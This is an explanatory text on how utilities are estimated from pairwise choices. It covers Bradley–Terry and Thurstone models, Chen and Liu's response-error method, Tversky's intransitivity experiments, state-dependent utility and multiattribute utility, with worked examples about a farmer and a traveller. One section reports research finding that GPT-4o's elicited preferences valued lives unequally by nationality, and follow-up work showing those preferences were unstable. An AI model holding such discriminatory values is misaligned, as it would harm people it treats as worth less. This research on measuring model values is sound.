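The x's are measured features, such as cost and travel time, and the analyst estimates the weights β from choices. Suppose a farmer's estimated weights are 0.05 per sack of grain and −0.1 per day of work. A harvest of 100 sacks that takes 30 days scores 5 − 3 = 2, and so does one of 80 sacks that takes 20 days. The ratio of the weights shows that she would give up two sacks to save a day of work. People find exchange rates like this hard to state directly.

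McFadden's best-known test concerned BART, a rail system then under construction in the San Francisco area. His group fitted a model to commuters' existing journeys and predicted that 6.3% would use the new trains. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. In his Nobel lecture, McFadden admitted that some luck was involved, given the margin of error.

A weighted sum may have the wrong shape, for instance when extra grain matters less to a farmer who already has plenty. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) avoided choosing a shape in advance by using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. They assumed that items with similar features probably have similar scores. They combined this prior with Thurstone's Case V formula for the choices, then calculated the most probable scores and an approximate range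 of uncertainty around them.

Suppose every score starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of two similar harvests have a correlation of 0.8. If the analyst learns that the first harvest scores 1.2, the expected score of the second becomes 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and its standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. For a harvest with little in common with the first, the expected score would stay near 0 and the standard deviation near 1. The method therefore predicts the scores of new items and shows which predictions are unreliable. The predictions depend on the analyst's measure of similarity, but the parameters of that measure can be estimated from the data.

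### Estimating utility and response error together

When the options are gambles, the analyst can replace their separate scores with expected utilities. In Chen and Liu's model, a person chooses gamble W over gamble Y with this probability:

P(W over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(EU(W) − EU(Y))/σ)

The parameter σ now measures response error. A person with a very small σ nearly always chooses the gamble with higher expected utility, while one with a very large σ chooses almost at random. Many earlier models fixed σ at 1 or assumed a particular formula for the utility function. Chen and Liu estimate σ and the utilities together without assuming a formula.

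The farmer's choices can illustrate why this is possible. Let a be the utility of millet in a wet year, with the best and worst harvests at 1 and 0. She chooses the millet over an even chance of the best harvest 8 times out of 10, but over a 0.8 chance of it only 4 times out of 10. Taking log-odds gives two equations:

(a − 0.5)/σ = 1.386

(a − 0.8)/σ = −0.405

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.3/σ = 1.792, so σ is about 0.167 and a is about 0.73. The change from 0.5 to 0.8 is a known difference in utility, and her choices show how much it affects her answers. Comparing only sure outcomes would not provide a known difference, which is one reason to ask separately whether Bradley–Terry scores are utilities.

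Chen and Liu's full method works with amounts of money and proceeds as follows:

1. List every amount that appears in the gambles, and treat the utility of each one divided by σ as an unknown.
2. Require these values to start at 0, never fall as the amount rises, and rise by less and less per dollar. A further constraint limits how steep the curve can be.
3. Find the values that make the observed choices most probable. This is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the best fit without getting stuck at an inferior one.
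4. Divide all the values by the one for the largest amount. This sets the top utility to 1, and σ is 1 divided by the value at the top before rescaling.

If a permitted utility function agrees with every choice, the best-fitting σ is as close to zero as the analyst allows, much as Bradley–Terry scores become infinite. If no permitted function gives the chosen gambles a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, σ becomes infinite. The choices are then random under the fitted model, although the person may have preferences that the model's constraints rule out.

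Those constraints are substantial because utilities that rise by less and less imply risk aversion. Most of the usable curves in the Stanford experiment would not have met this requirement. Chen and Liu show how to drop it, but this requires more answers. Like lottery equivalents, the model also assumes that people weigh outcomes by the stated probabilities, so if they consistently overweight small chances, the estimated utilities will be distorted.

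Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated respondent. In one test, the gambles involved 200 amounts of money. With questions varied enough to determine every utility, the total error fell from 4.57 after 200 questions to 1.62 after 1,000. With more repetitive questions it fell from 5.48 to 2.57, so the varied questions gave similar accuracy with roughly half as many answers. In another test, with 50 amounts, the error barely shrank as questions were added when σ was fixed at a wrong value.

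The simulated respondent was much less consistent than people are. Its utilities ran from 0 to 1 and its σ was 10, so it would have chosen the best outcome over the worst only about 52.5% of the time. A person who repeats 80% of her choices would pick the option she prefers about 89% of the time, if all the choices were equally hard. The method estimated utilities divided by σ, which ranged from 0 to 0.1, but its largest error still averaged 0.15 after 1,000 well-chosen questions. The simulation therefore confirms that the error shrinks, but it is little help in estimating how many questions a real person would need to answer.

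### When inconsistency is not random

All these models assume that people have a stable order of preference and depart from it at random. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who depart from it systematically. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

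Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the two ends of the series and choose the better chance. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern and had them judge each pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to prefer the larger prize between neighbours but the better chance between the ends, so their preferences formed a cycle.

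No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Tversky explained the pattern with a lexicographic semiorder, a rule under which a person compares probabilities first and considers the prizes only if the probabilities are too close to matter. A student following this rule would usually choose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one. But suppose he chooses the larger prize 70% of the time in each of the four neighbouring pairs. Bradley–Terry then predicts that he will choose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one about 97% of the time.

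The evidence for stable cycles is weaker than it first appeared. Tversky had selected his students for the pattern, and when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, they found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) ran a similar experiment and found that most of the choices could be explained by a model in which a person's ranking is always transitive but varies between occasions. Under this model, the person has no single set of true scores for an analyst to find, even though her choices on any one occasion are consistent.

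Similar options can distort the scores even when the choices contain no cycle. *Elimination by Aspects* (Tversky, 1972) discusses Savage's example of a person torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. She would certainly prefer Paris plus one dollar to Paris alone, but the extra dollar wouldn't settle her choice between Paris and Rome. If she chooses Paris plus a dollar over Paris 99% of the time, and Paris over Rome half the time, Bradley–Terry implies that she will choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time. The formula assigns very different scores to two options whose difference is small but easy to see. Chen and Liu's model has the same weakness, because its response error doesn't depend on how similar the gambles are.

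Tversky solved this with a model in which people consider one aspect at a time, with more important aspects more likely to come up, and eliminate the options that lack it. Aspects that two options share have no effect. The dollar decides the choice between the two Paris trips because it is their only difference, but it matters little when either trip is compared with Rome. Thurstone's general law can also handle the example, since impressions of the two Paris trips would rise and fall together. When their correlation r is close to 1, even a tiny difference in score is easy to detect. But the analyst then has to estimate correlations, which Case V was designed to avoid.

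Luce's axiom fails more directly when an extra option changes the odds between the others. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% chose the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% took it, but the share choosing the elegant one rose to 46%. The odds of choosing the elegant pen over the money rose from 0.56 to 0.88, when under the axiom they should have stayed the same. Psychologists have since built models that can reproduce such effects, in which people accumulate evidence by comparing the available options with one another. Asking about two options at a time keeps decoys like the less attractive pen out of each question, but Simonson and Tversky found that options people had seen earlier could also affect their choices.

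### Language models as respondents

Researchers have also fitted these models to the choices of AI systems. DeLLMa fits Bradley–Terry scores to rankings that a language model makes on a user's behalf. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied what language models themselves appear to prefer. They gave each model pairs from a list of about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and required it to choose one outcome from each pair. They presented each pair several times, in both orders, then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean and spread.

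Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores fitted the choices of more capable models better. In the largest models they tested, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. They also included gambles, and in larger models a gamble's score was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

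A good fit shows that the answers to one kind of question agree with one another, but not that the model would give similar answers to a different kind. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether language models' stated preferences stay the same when the questions are presented differently, and found them highly unstable. They also re-examined the comparisons between lives in different countries and found that GPT-4o usually said it had no preference when allowed to, so much of the apparent ranking came from forcing it to choose.

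Averaging over both orders can also make position bias look like indifference. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time, so the fit will give the two outcomes equal scores, as it would for a model that is indifferent between them.

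## Does ranking state–action pairs give the utilities a decision needs?

Liu and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry scores to a language model's rankings of state–action pairs, then use the scores as utilities to find the action with the highest expected value. But the distances between the scores may have little to do with the user's attitude to risk, and the scores may misstate how much her choice of action matters in one state compared with another.

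### What the fit adds to a consistent ranking

The farmer's utilities for millet are 0.8 in a wet year and 0.7 in a dry one, so she should plant millet. Suppose she ranks the four state–action pairs and never contradicts herself. The calculations that follow are our own.

In the six comparisons, wet-year rice wins three times, wet-year millet twice, dry-year millet once and dry-year rice never. With no inconsistency to limit the scores, the analyst has to add a penalty or prior. If it treats high and low scores alike, the fit must be symmetrical, because turning the ranking upside down and swapping wins for losses gives the same data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores are therefore 1, 0.5 + x, 0.5 − x and 0, with x somewhere between 0 and 0.5. Millet's expected score is:

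0.6 × (0.5 + x) + 0.4 × (0.5 − x) = 0.5 + 0.2x

Since x is below 0.5, millet's score is always below rice's 0.6. The analyst will therefore recommend rice to every farmer with this ranking, including the one who should plant millet. With a prior of one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent, x is about 0.15 and millet scores 0.53. A prior one-tenth as strong changes the fitted scores by less than 0.01. The fitted scores are close to the evenly spaced values 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, so the fit adds almost no information beyond the ranking.

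The scores also depend on which other pairs the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds sorghum, which does worse than millet in both kinds of year but better than rice in a dry one. Nobody with this ranking should plant sorghum, but including its two pairs, both ranked below millet's, raises millet's scores from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.77 and 0.59 under the same fit. Millet's expected score rises to 0.70, so the recommendation changes from rice to millet. The new recommendation is right for this farmer only by luck, because a farmer with the same ranking who should plant rice would get the same advice.

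The scores also depend on how the analyst converts a ranking into comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe two methods. One compares every item in the ranking with every other, as above. The other records only that the top item beat each of the rest, which may help when the worse items are hard to compare accurately. Applied to the farmer's single ranking of four state–action pairs, the second method gives wet-year rice a score of 1 and everything else 0, so millet's expected score is 0. Further rankings of different batches would separate the lower pairs, but the distances between scores would still depend partly on the conversion.

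### Choice frequencies as a measure of utility

If the farmer sometimes contradicts herself, her answers contain more information. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, worked out when choice frequencies determine an interval scale. Let p(a, b) be how often a person chooses a over b. The main condition is:

if p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d), then p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d)

If the outcomes also vary finely enough to produce every intermediate frequency, there is a function u for which p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Only the zero and unit of u are arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry model always meets the main condition, because each frequency in it depends only on the difference between two scores.

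Real choices may not meet this condition. Suppose the traveller who is torn between Paris (b) and Rome (d) chooses Paris plus a dollar (a) over Paris alone 99% of the time, and Florence (c) over either city 80% of the time. Since 99% is more than 80%, the condition requires her to choose Paris plus a dollar over Florence at least as often as she chooses Paris over Rome, which is half the time. But the extra dollar hardly changes how Paris compares with Florence, so she will probably choose Paris plus a dollar over Florence only about 20% of the time.

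Even when the condition holds, she may not choose between gambles by averaging u. Guaranteeing that she does takes a further assumption, such as Chen and Liu's that the same response error σ applies to every gamble. A sure outcome is a gamble with only one result, so for sure outcomes their formula becomes Bradley–Terry with scores u(i)/σ, where u(i) is the utility of outcome i. If the model is right, Bradley–Terry scores are utilities in a different unit, and comparisons between sure outcomes are enough to find them.

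The main weakness is the assumption that σ is the same for every question. Chen and Liu mention an alternative by Buschena and Zilberman in which the size of the error varies between decision problems. If the farmer finds it easier to compare two harvests of the same crop, she will make fewer mistakes on those pairs, and the fitted utilities within each pair will be too far apart.

Even if σ is constant, large gaps are hard to estimate because they produce very few errors. Suppose σ is 0.1 for the farmer who should plant millet. She will choose wet-year rice over wet-year millet 88% of the time and wet-year millet over dry-year millet 73% of the time, which is enough variation to estimate both gaps. But she will choose the failed rice crop over dry-year millet only about once in 1,100 questions. In 100 questions about that pair, she will probably make no mistakes, so the analyst can't distinguish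 the true gap of 0.7 from a much larger one. The estimate of that gap therefore depends heavily on the prior, even though the gap's size is the main reason she should plant millet.

Whether a ranking is enough depends on how the utilities will be used. Chen and Liu note that researchers use pairwise comparisons to learn reward functions for language models, ordinal utilities for recommendation systems and cardinal utilities for financial decisions. A system that recommends one film from a list needs only the order of the utilities, but an investor choosing between uncertain returns also needs the distances between them, so Chen and Liu ask about gambles.

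### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

An analyst could also ask the farmer directly whether one improvement is bigger than another. Most economists had rejected this kind of question by the 1940s because purchases don't reveal the answer. With enough answers, the analyst can construct a value function v, which measures strength of preference on an interval scale without using gambles.

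Even an accurate value function may not be the right one to average. In 1982 the decision analysts James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin separated strength of preference from a person's attitude to risk. On their account, the utility function u that describes choices between gambles is a transformation of v, and the shape of the transformation shows how she feels about risking value itself. One possible form is:

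u = (1 − e^(−cv)) / (1 − e^(−c))

A positive c means the farmer is cautious even after allowing for how much she values each outcome. Suppose her strengths of preference are 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and c is 1.69. Her utilities for the two millet harvests are then 0.78 and 0.70. Averaging v gives 0.56 for millet and 0.60 for rice, while averaging u gives 0.75 for millet and 0.60 for rice. She should plant millet, although an analyst who measured only the strength of her preferences would recommend rice.

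If c were always close to zero, the distinction would matter little in practice. Roman Krzysztofowicz measured both functions in the same people in the early 1980s and found that they generally differed. But the comparison is difficult because the certainty effect can also make people look cautious about risk. It is safest to get the distances from choices between gambles, with the usual precautions, since the decision itself is a choice between gambles.

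### Rescaling utilities within a state

If the farmer's choices between actions are perfectly consistent and an analyst finds probabilities and utilities that explain all of them, other probabilities and utilities will explain them equally well. The analyst can multiply every utility in a state by a positive constant, divide that state's probability by the same constant, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. This table doubles the dry-year utilities for the farmer who should plant rice.

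| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wet year | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Probability of a dry year | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Rice, wet year | 1 | 1 |
| Millet, wet year | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Millet, dry year | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rice, dry year | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of rice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Expected utility of millet | 0.56 | 0.70 |

To see why this always works, let k(θ) be the constant for state θ. Multiplying and dividing by k(θ) cancels out in every term of the expected utility. The only lasting change comes from rescaling the probabilities, which divides every action's expected utility by the same number:

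EU′(a) = EU(a) / Σ [π(θ)/k(θ)], with the sum over every state θ

In the table that number is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. No choice between actions can show whether the farmer thinks dry years are fairly likely, or thinks they are less likely but cares twice as much about what happens in them.

An analyst who only wants to reproduce the farmer's choices can use either column. Some decision theorists therefore stop at the product of probability and utility for each pair. Baccelli (2015) says in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that this product is enough to predict many kinds of economic behaviour. But the analyst may want to replace the farmer's beliefs with a weather forecast. If the forecast gives a 0.6 chance of a wet year, rice has the higher expected utility under the original utilities (0.60 to 0.56), but millet does under the rescaled ones (0.76 to 0.60). The same problem can arise in Liu and colleagues'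 method, which forecasts the states and elicits the utilities in separate steps.

### Savage's assumption and Aumann's objection

Savage's theory gets a single set of probabilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Two of his postulates express most of this idea. One requires that if a person prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it whichever event occurs, unless she treats the event as impossible. The other requires that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than sunshine for a $10 prize, she should do the same for a $100 prize.

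In the farmer's case, Savage's assumption would mean that a sack of grain is worth as much to her after a good rainy season as in a drought. The rescaled column may be closer to the truth if grain matters twice as much to her when it is scarce.

The economist Robert Aumann objected to the assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). He described a man, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Smith is a surgeon, his wife wants his honest opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to find it by offering him bets on the result. Smith values money normally if she lives, but the bets can mislead the theorist in four ways, depending on how Smith would feel about money if she died.

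| How Smith would react to her death | Utility of $x if she dies | His real belief that she will live | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes more cautious | √x | 1/2 | The answer changes with the stakes |
| He renounces money | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| He stops caring about anything | Constant | 1/2 | Her death is impossible |
| He enjoys money half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | She is twice as likely to live as to die |

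In the first case, suppose one bet pays only if an event with a 10% chance occurs, and the event can occur only if she lives. Another bet pays if she dies, which he thinks has a 50% chance. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the second 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he takes the first. With a prize of $9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he takes the second. His choices break Savage's rule that the size of the prize should not change which event he prefers to bet on, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong.

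The last two cases show no sign of a problem. Smith's bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates, yet the analyst infers the wrong probabilities from them. Baccelli concludes that satisfying the postulates makes it possible to describe a person as having the same utility function in every state, but doesn't show that the description is true. The same choices fit infinitely many combinations of beliefs and state-dependent utilities.

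Savage replied that the example described the outcomes incorrectly. They should be "$50 and his wife is alive" and "$50 and his wife is dead", rather than just $50, and Smith's feelings about each need not vary with the state. Describing outcomes this way is similar to treating a state–action pair as an outcome.

Baccelli objects that the reply creates impossible actions. Savage's theory requires preferences between all assignments of outcomes to states, including one in which Smith receives "$50 and his wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. For the farmer, one impossible action would produce a wet-year rice harvest in a dry year. Baccelli also argues that the new description rules out state-dependent utility, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

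### Hypothetical comparisons across states

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) proposed asking people for comparisons that ordinary choices can't provide. Their theory combines two kinds of preference.

1. The person compares actions in the usual way. Her choices reveal the product of probability and utility for each state, but not the two factors.
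2. She compares gambles over state–outcome pairs whose probabilities are part of the question. Her own beliefs about the states should not affect these answers, so they reveal the utilities.
3. Dividing the products by the utilities gives her probabilities.

Suppose the farmer's choices show that getting rice instead of millet in a wet year is worth 24 units to her, and getting millet instead of rice in a dry year is worth 20. Her answers about hypothetical gambles put the utility gaps at 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. Dividing each value by its utility gap gives relative weights of 24/0.4 = 60 for a wet year and 20/0.5 = 40 for a dry one, so she considers a wet year 60% likely. The standard gambles over her harvests are already hypothetical gambles of this kind, because they offer harvests from wet and dry years at stated odds.

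The two sets of preferences have to agree. If two actions differ only in what they yield in a dry year, her choice between them should match her choice between the corresponding hypothetical gambles. Karni and Schmeidler proved that under this condition and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the utilities are unique up to a choice of one zero and one unit shared by all the states. The probabilities are unique too, provided that in every state the person prefers some outcomes to others. If Smith would stop caring about anything after his wife's death, the method can detect that indifference but can't recover how likely he thinks her death is.

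Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a football fan deciding whether to watch a game at the stadium or on television. The fan can easily say which he would prefer if the chance of rain were 15%. He would find it harder to compare being at the stadium in the rain with being at home in the sunshine, because nobody ever has to choose between the two. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine a real situation that requires this choice, but they consider the comparison conceivable.

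They point out that some real choices do change the probabilities of different states. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her chances of dying on the journey, and so reveals a preference between situations with different odds. This defence helps only when people can influence the state, so it doesn't cover Smith, who can't affect the operation, or the farmer, who can't make it rain.

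Baccelli uses the term "impossible choices" for comparisons between an option under one set of beliefs and another option under a different set. A person chooses with one set of beliefs at a time, so her choices can't reveal these preferences. In 1983 Karni and co-authors tried using hypothetical questions that all assumed the same probabilities, but later work proved that the answers don't uniquely identify a person's beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, returned to Savage's framework and again found that more than one set of probabilities would fit, so they offered an economic reason for selecting one. Baccelli accepts the hypothetical comparisons despite the objection, arguing that any complete solution must use information beyond choices.

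People can at least answer such questions. The students in Murcia compared years in full health with years in conditions they had presumably never had, though their answers varied considerably with the form of the question. Ranking state–action pairs involves similar comparisons without the gambles. When the farmer ranks wet-year rice above dry-year millet, she is comparing two kinds of year that she can't choose between.

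Such rankings also mix how good a state is with how much the action matters in it. Suppose wet years also flood the house of the farmer who should plant millet, which lowers both wet-year utilities by 0.5. The flood does the same damage whichever crop she plants, so millet still leads rice by 0.16 in expected utility. But her ranking changes to dry-year millet, wet-year rice, wet-year millet and dry-year rice. With the same prior as before, the fitted scores are 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, and the expected scores are 0.61 for millet and 0.39 for rice. The fit recommended rice without the flood and now recommends millet, although the flood should have no effect on the decision.

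Gambles over the pairs avoid this error because they measure the gaps within each state as well as the difference between states. An analyst can also check the answers by asking the farmer how likely she thinks a wet year is. Suppose she had given the dry-year gap as 0.8 instead of 0.5. The division would then give 60 and 25, implying that she thinks a wet year is about 71% likely. If she says 60%, either that probability or one of her other answers needs revising. The check relies on her stating her beliefs accurately, but it can reveal a mistake that her choices between crops never would.

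## How can a few comparisons cover very many outcomes?

Even booking a flight can involve hundreds of state–action pairs. Suppose a traveller cares about the class (3 options), the number of connections (3), the duration (5) and the delay (5). She chooses the first three when she books, but the delay is a state she can't control. There are 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 possible bookings, each with five possible delays, which makes 225 state–action pairs.

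If the utility of a flight is the sum of separate scores for its class, connections, duration and delay, she needs only 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16 scores. The reduction grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five levels each give almost ten million possible outcomes but require only 50 scores.

### When utilities can be added

An additive utility function requires a strong condition on preferences. According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), the person must be indifferent between any two gambles if each level of each attribute is equally likely in both, however the gambles combine those levels. The two gambles below, decided by a coin toss, are an example.

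| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | Nonstop, two hours late | One connection, on time |
| Gamble B | Nonstop, on time | One connection, two hours late |

Both gambles give an even chance of a connection and an even chance of a delay, so someone with an additive utility function would find them equally good. But many travellers would prefer gamble A, because a delay does much more harm when it makes them miss a connection. Suppose a traveller's utilities are 1 for nonstop and on time, 0.8 for nonstop and late, 0.7 for connecting and on time, and 0 for connecting and late. Gamble A then has an expected utility of 0.75, and gamble B has 0.5. An additive function that matched the first three utilities would give the late connecting flight 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 instead of 0.

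A generalized additive function solves this by scoring connections and delay together, in one table with 3 × 5 = 15 entries. Class and duration keep their separate scores, for a total of 23 numbers. The tables can also overlap. If long journeys are more bearable with a break, duration needs a table with connections too:

u(flight) = u₁(connections, delay) + u₂(connections, duration) + u₃(class)

This function has 15 + 15 + 3 = 33 entries, still far fewer than 225. It also requires a weaker condition on preferences. The traveller must be indifferent between two gambles only if they give the same probability to every combination within each table. Gambles A and B give different probabilities to a late connecting flight, so she may prefer one of them. Peter Fishburn, who introduced these models in the 1960s, proved that preferences fit such a function exactly when they meet this condition.

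Overlapping tables make individual entries hard to interpret. An analyst could add 0.3 to every nonstop entry in the first table and subtract 0.3 from every nonstop entry in the second. Every flight would keep the same total, but the order of entries within each table could change. Asking the traveller for the entries one table at a time would therefore make little sense.

Fishburn dealt with this by choosing a default level for each attribute, such as a seven-hour duration and no delay. With the class held fixed, the utility of any flight is then:

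u(connections, delay, duration) = u(connections, delay, 7 hours) + u(connections, no delay, duration) − u(connections, no delay, 7 hours)

Every term on the right is the utility of a possible flight, so the traveller can answer questions about it. The subtraction avoids counting the value of the connections twice.

Describing complete outcomes is still a burden when there are dozens of attributes, but Braziunas and Boutilier showed that most questions can leave out most of the attributes. To fill in the table for connections and delay, the analyst offers gambles over those two attributes and fixes duration at its default, because duration shares a table with connections. The analyst doesn't need to mention class. The analyst then asks a few questions about complete outcomes to put the tables on a common scale. Braziunas and Boutilier tried their method on a problem with 26 variables and found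 the computation fast enough for a live interview. However, the analyst must know beforehand which attributes interact, and a missing table would cause the same kind of error as the additive function makes with the late connecting flight.

### Conjoint measurement

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that preferences between sure outcomes, rather than gambles, can also justify adding. An additive value function represents the preferences if at least three attributes matter, preferences vary continuously, and the trade-offs among any group of attributes never depend on the levels of the rest. In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave conditions that also work for two attributes. They called their theory conjoint measurement because it measures the attributes jointly, using only a person's ranking of combinations.

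Suppose a traveller finds a 5-hour flight that arrives an hour late as good as a 6.5-hour flight that arrives on time. She also finds a 6.5-hour flight that arrives an hour late as good as a 7.5-hour flight that arrives on time. If v gives the value of each duration and w the value of each delay, her answers mean that:

v(5) − v(6.5) = w(on time) − w(1 hour late)

v(6.5) − v(7.5) = w(on time) − w(1 hour late)

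Going from 5 to 6.5 hours is therefore exactly as bad for her as going from 6.5 to 7.5. Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method finds equal steps in the same way, but uses an uncertain event instead of the second attribute.

Choices can also show that no additive function exists. Let a, b and c be durations and x, y and z delays. Luce and Tukey's main condition, known as double cancellation, is:

if (a, x) is at least as good as (b, y), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, x), then (a, z) is at least as good as (c, y)

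If the value function is additive, each preference is an inequality between sums. Adding the first two inequalities cancels b and x and leaves the third, so a traveller who breaks this rule can't have an additive value function.

*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) calls the scale of the resulting numbers a conjoint interval scale. The analyst can choose a different zero for each attribute, but all the attributes must share one unit. That shared unit makes an hour of flying comparable with an hour of delay. The values still aren't suitable for averaging over uncertain delays, because preferences between flights with certain outcomes don't reveal the traveller's attitude to risk.

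### Keeney and Raiffa's procedure

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a practical procedure for decisions with both several attributes and uncertainty, and published it as a book in 1976. Keeney (1975) sets out the main theory in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. It relies on two kinds of independence:

- Preferential independence means that the trade-offs between two attributes don't depend on the levels of the others.
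- Utility independence means that choices between gambles over one attribute don't depend on the levels of the others.

Suppose there are three or more attributes, one of them is utility independent of the rest, and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function must then take one of two forms. The first is additive and the second multiplicative:

u(x) = Σ kᵢ × uᵢ(xᵢ), summed over every attribute i

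1 + k × u(x) = Π [1 + k × kᵢ × uᵢ(xᵢ)], multiplied over every attribute i

Here uᵢ is a local function that runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute i to 1 at the best, and kᵢ is the attribute's scaling constant. With two attributes, the same result holds if each is utility independent of the other. The analyst finds the function in four steps.

1. Check with a few choices that the independence conditions hold.
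2. Find each local function with standard gambles in which only that attribute varies.
3. Find each scaling constant by asking about an outcome with attribute i at its best level and every other attribute at its worst. The constant is the chance of getting the best level of everything, and otherwise the worst of everything, that would be equally good.
4. Add up the constants. If they total 1, the function is additive. If not, it is multiplicative, and k is the nonzero solution above −1 of 1 + k = Π (1 + k × kᵢ).

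A scaling constant doesn't have the ambiguity of an importance weight, because step 3 specifies the best and worst levels. For the flights, the procedure needs eight numbers for the levels between the best and worst, plus four scaling constants. If the conditions hold, these twelve numbers determine all 225 utilities.

The traveller who worries about missing connections shows how the multiplicative form works. To keep the example small, consider only connections and delay, with one connection and a two-hour delay as the worst levels. Her constants are 0.8 for connections and 0.7 for delay. They add up to 1.5, so k is about −0.89 and her utility function is:

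u = 0.8c + 0.7d − 0.5cd

Here c and d are the local scores for connections and delay. Avoiding the two-hour delay is worth 0.2 on a nonstop flight and 0.7 on a connecting one, so the function represents an interaction that an additive function can't. But the relative spacing of the delays has to be the same on both kinds of flight. If a one-hour delay has a local score of 0.6, its utility must be 60% of the way from the worst delay to no delay, whichever kind of flight it is. A traveller with a 90-minute layover might hardly mind a one-hour delay but would miss her connection after two hours, so this spacing would be wrong for her and she needs a full table for connections and delay.

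Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville applied these ideas in 1971, when Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. They assessed a utility function for the country's Director of Airports over six attributes: capacity, cost, safety, social disruption, noise and access time. A second model added less tangible matters such as political effects, flexibility and prestige. Keeney reports that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, though its effect on the final decision was unclear.

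Officials found the analysis useful, but that doesn't show that the function matched anyone's preferences. Keeney also describes a 1965 study by Yntema and Klem that checked this more directly. They assessed utility functions for 20 US Air Force pilots over three attributes that affect the safety of a landing: cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose the better situation in each of 40 pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged that the functions predicted these choices satisfactorily. They used a more flexible form than the multiplicative one, with eight scaling constants for the three attributes, so their result doesn't validate the simpler forms.

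### Fitting a function to whole alternatives

An analyst can ask a decision maker to compare complete alternatives and then look for scores that fit the answers, instead of building the utility function attribute by attribute. Greco and colleagues argue that this requires less mental effort from the decision maker. The analyst still has to assume a form for the function, usually an additive one.

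A hypothetical traveller has additive preferences. Flying nonstop instead of connecting is worth a to her, arriving on time instead of two hours late is worth b, and flying business class instead of economy is worth c. She makes three choices between flights of equal duration.

| Preferred flight | Rejected flight | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop, late, economy | Connecting, on time, economy | a > b |
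| Connecting, on time, economy | Connecting, late, business | b > c |
| Connecting, on time, business | Nonstop, late, economy | b + c > a |

A linear programme can find values that fit. Each comparison gets an error term e, which is the amount by which the values fail to explain the choice:

minimise e₁ + e₂ + e₃, subject to

- a − b + e₁ ≥ 0.01
- b − c + e₂ ≥ 0.01
- b + c − a + e₃ ≥ 0.01
- a + b + c = 1
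- a, b, c, e₁, e₂ and e₃ are all at least 0

The 0.01 is an arbitrary small margin that rules out ties. Many sets of values reduce the total error to zero, its minimum. The table shows three of these sets and the expected values they give two more flights. Flight X is nonstop, in economy and certain to be late, so its value is a. Flight Y is connecting, in business class and has an even chance of being on time, so its expected value is c + b/2.

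| a | b | c | Flight X | Flight Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.285 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.475 |

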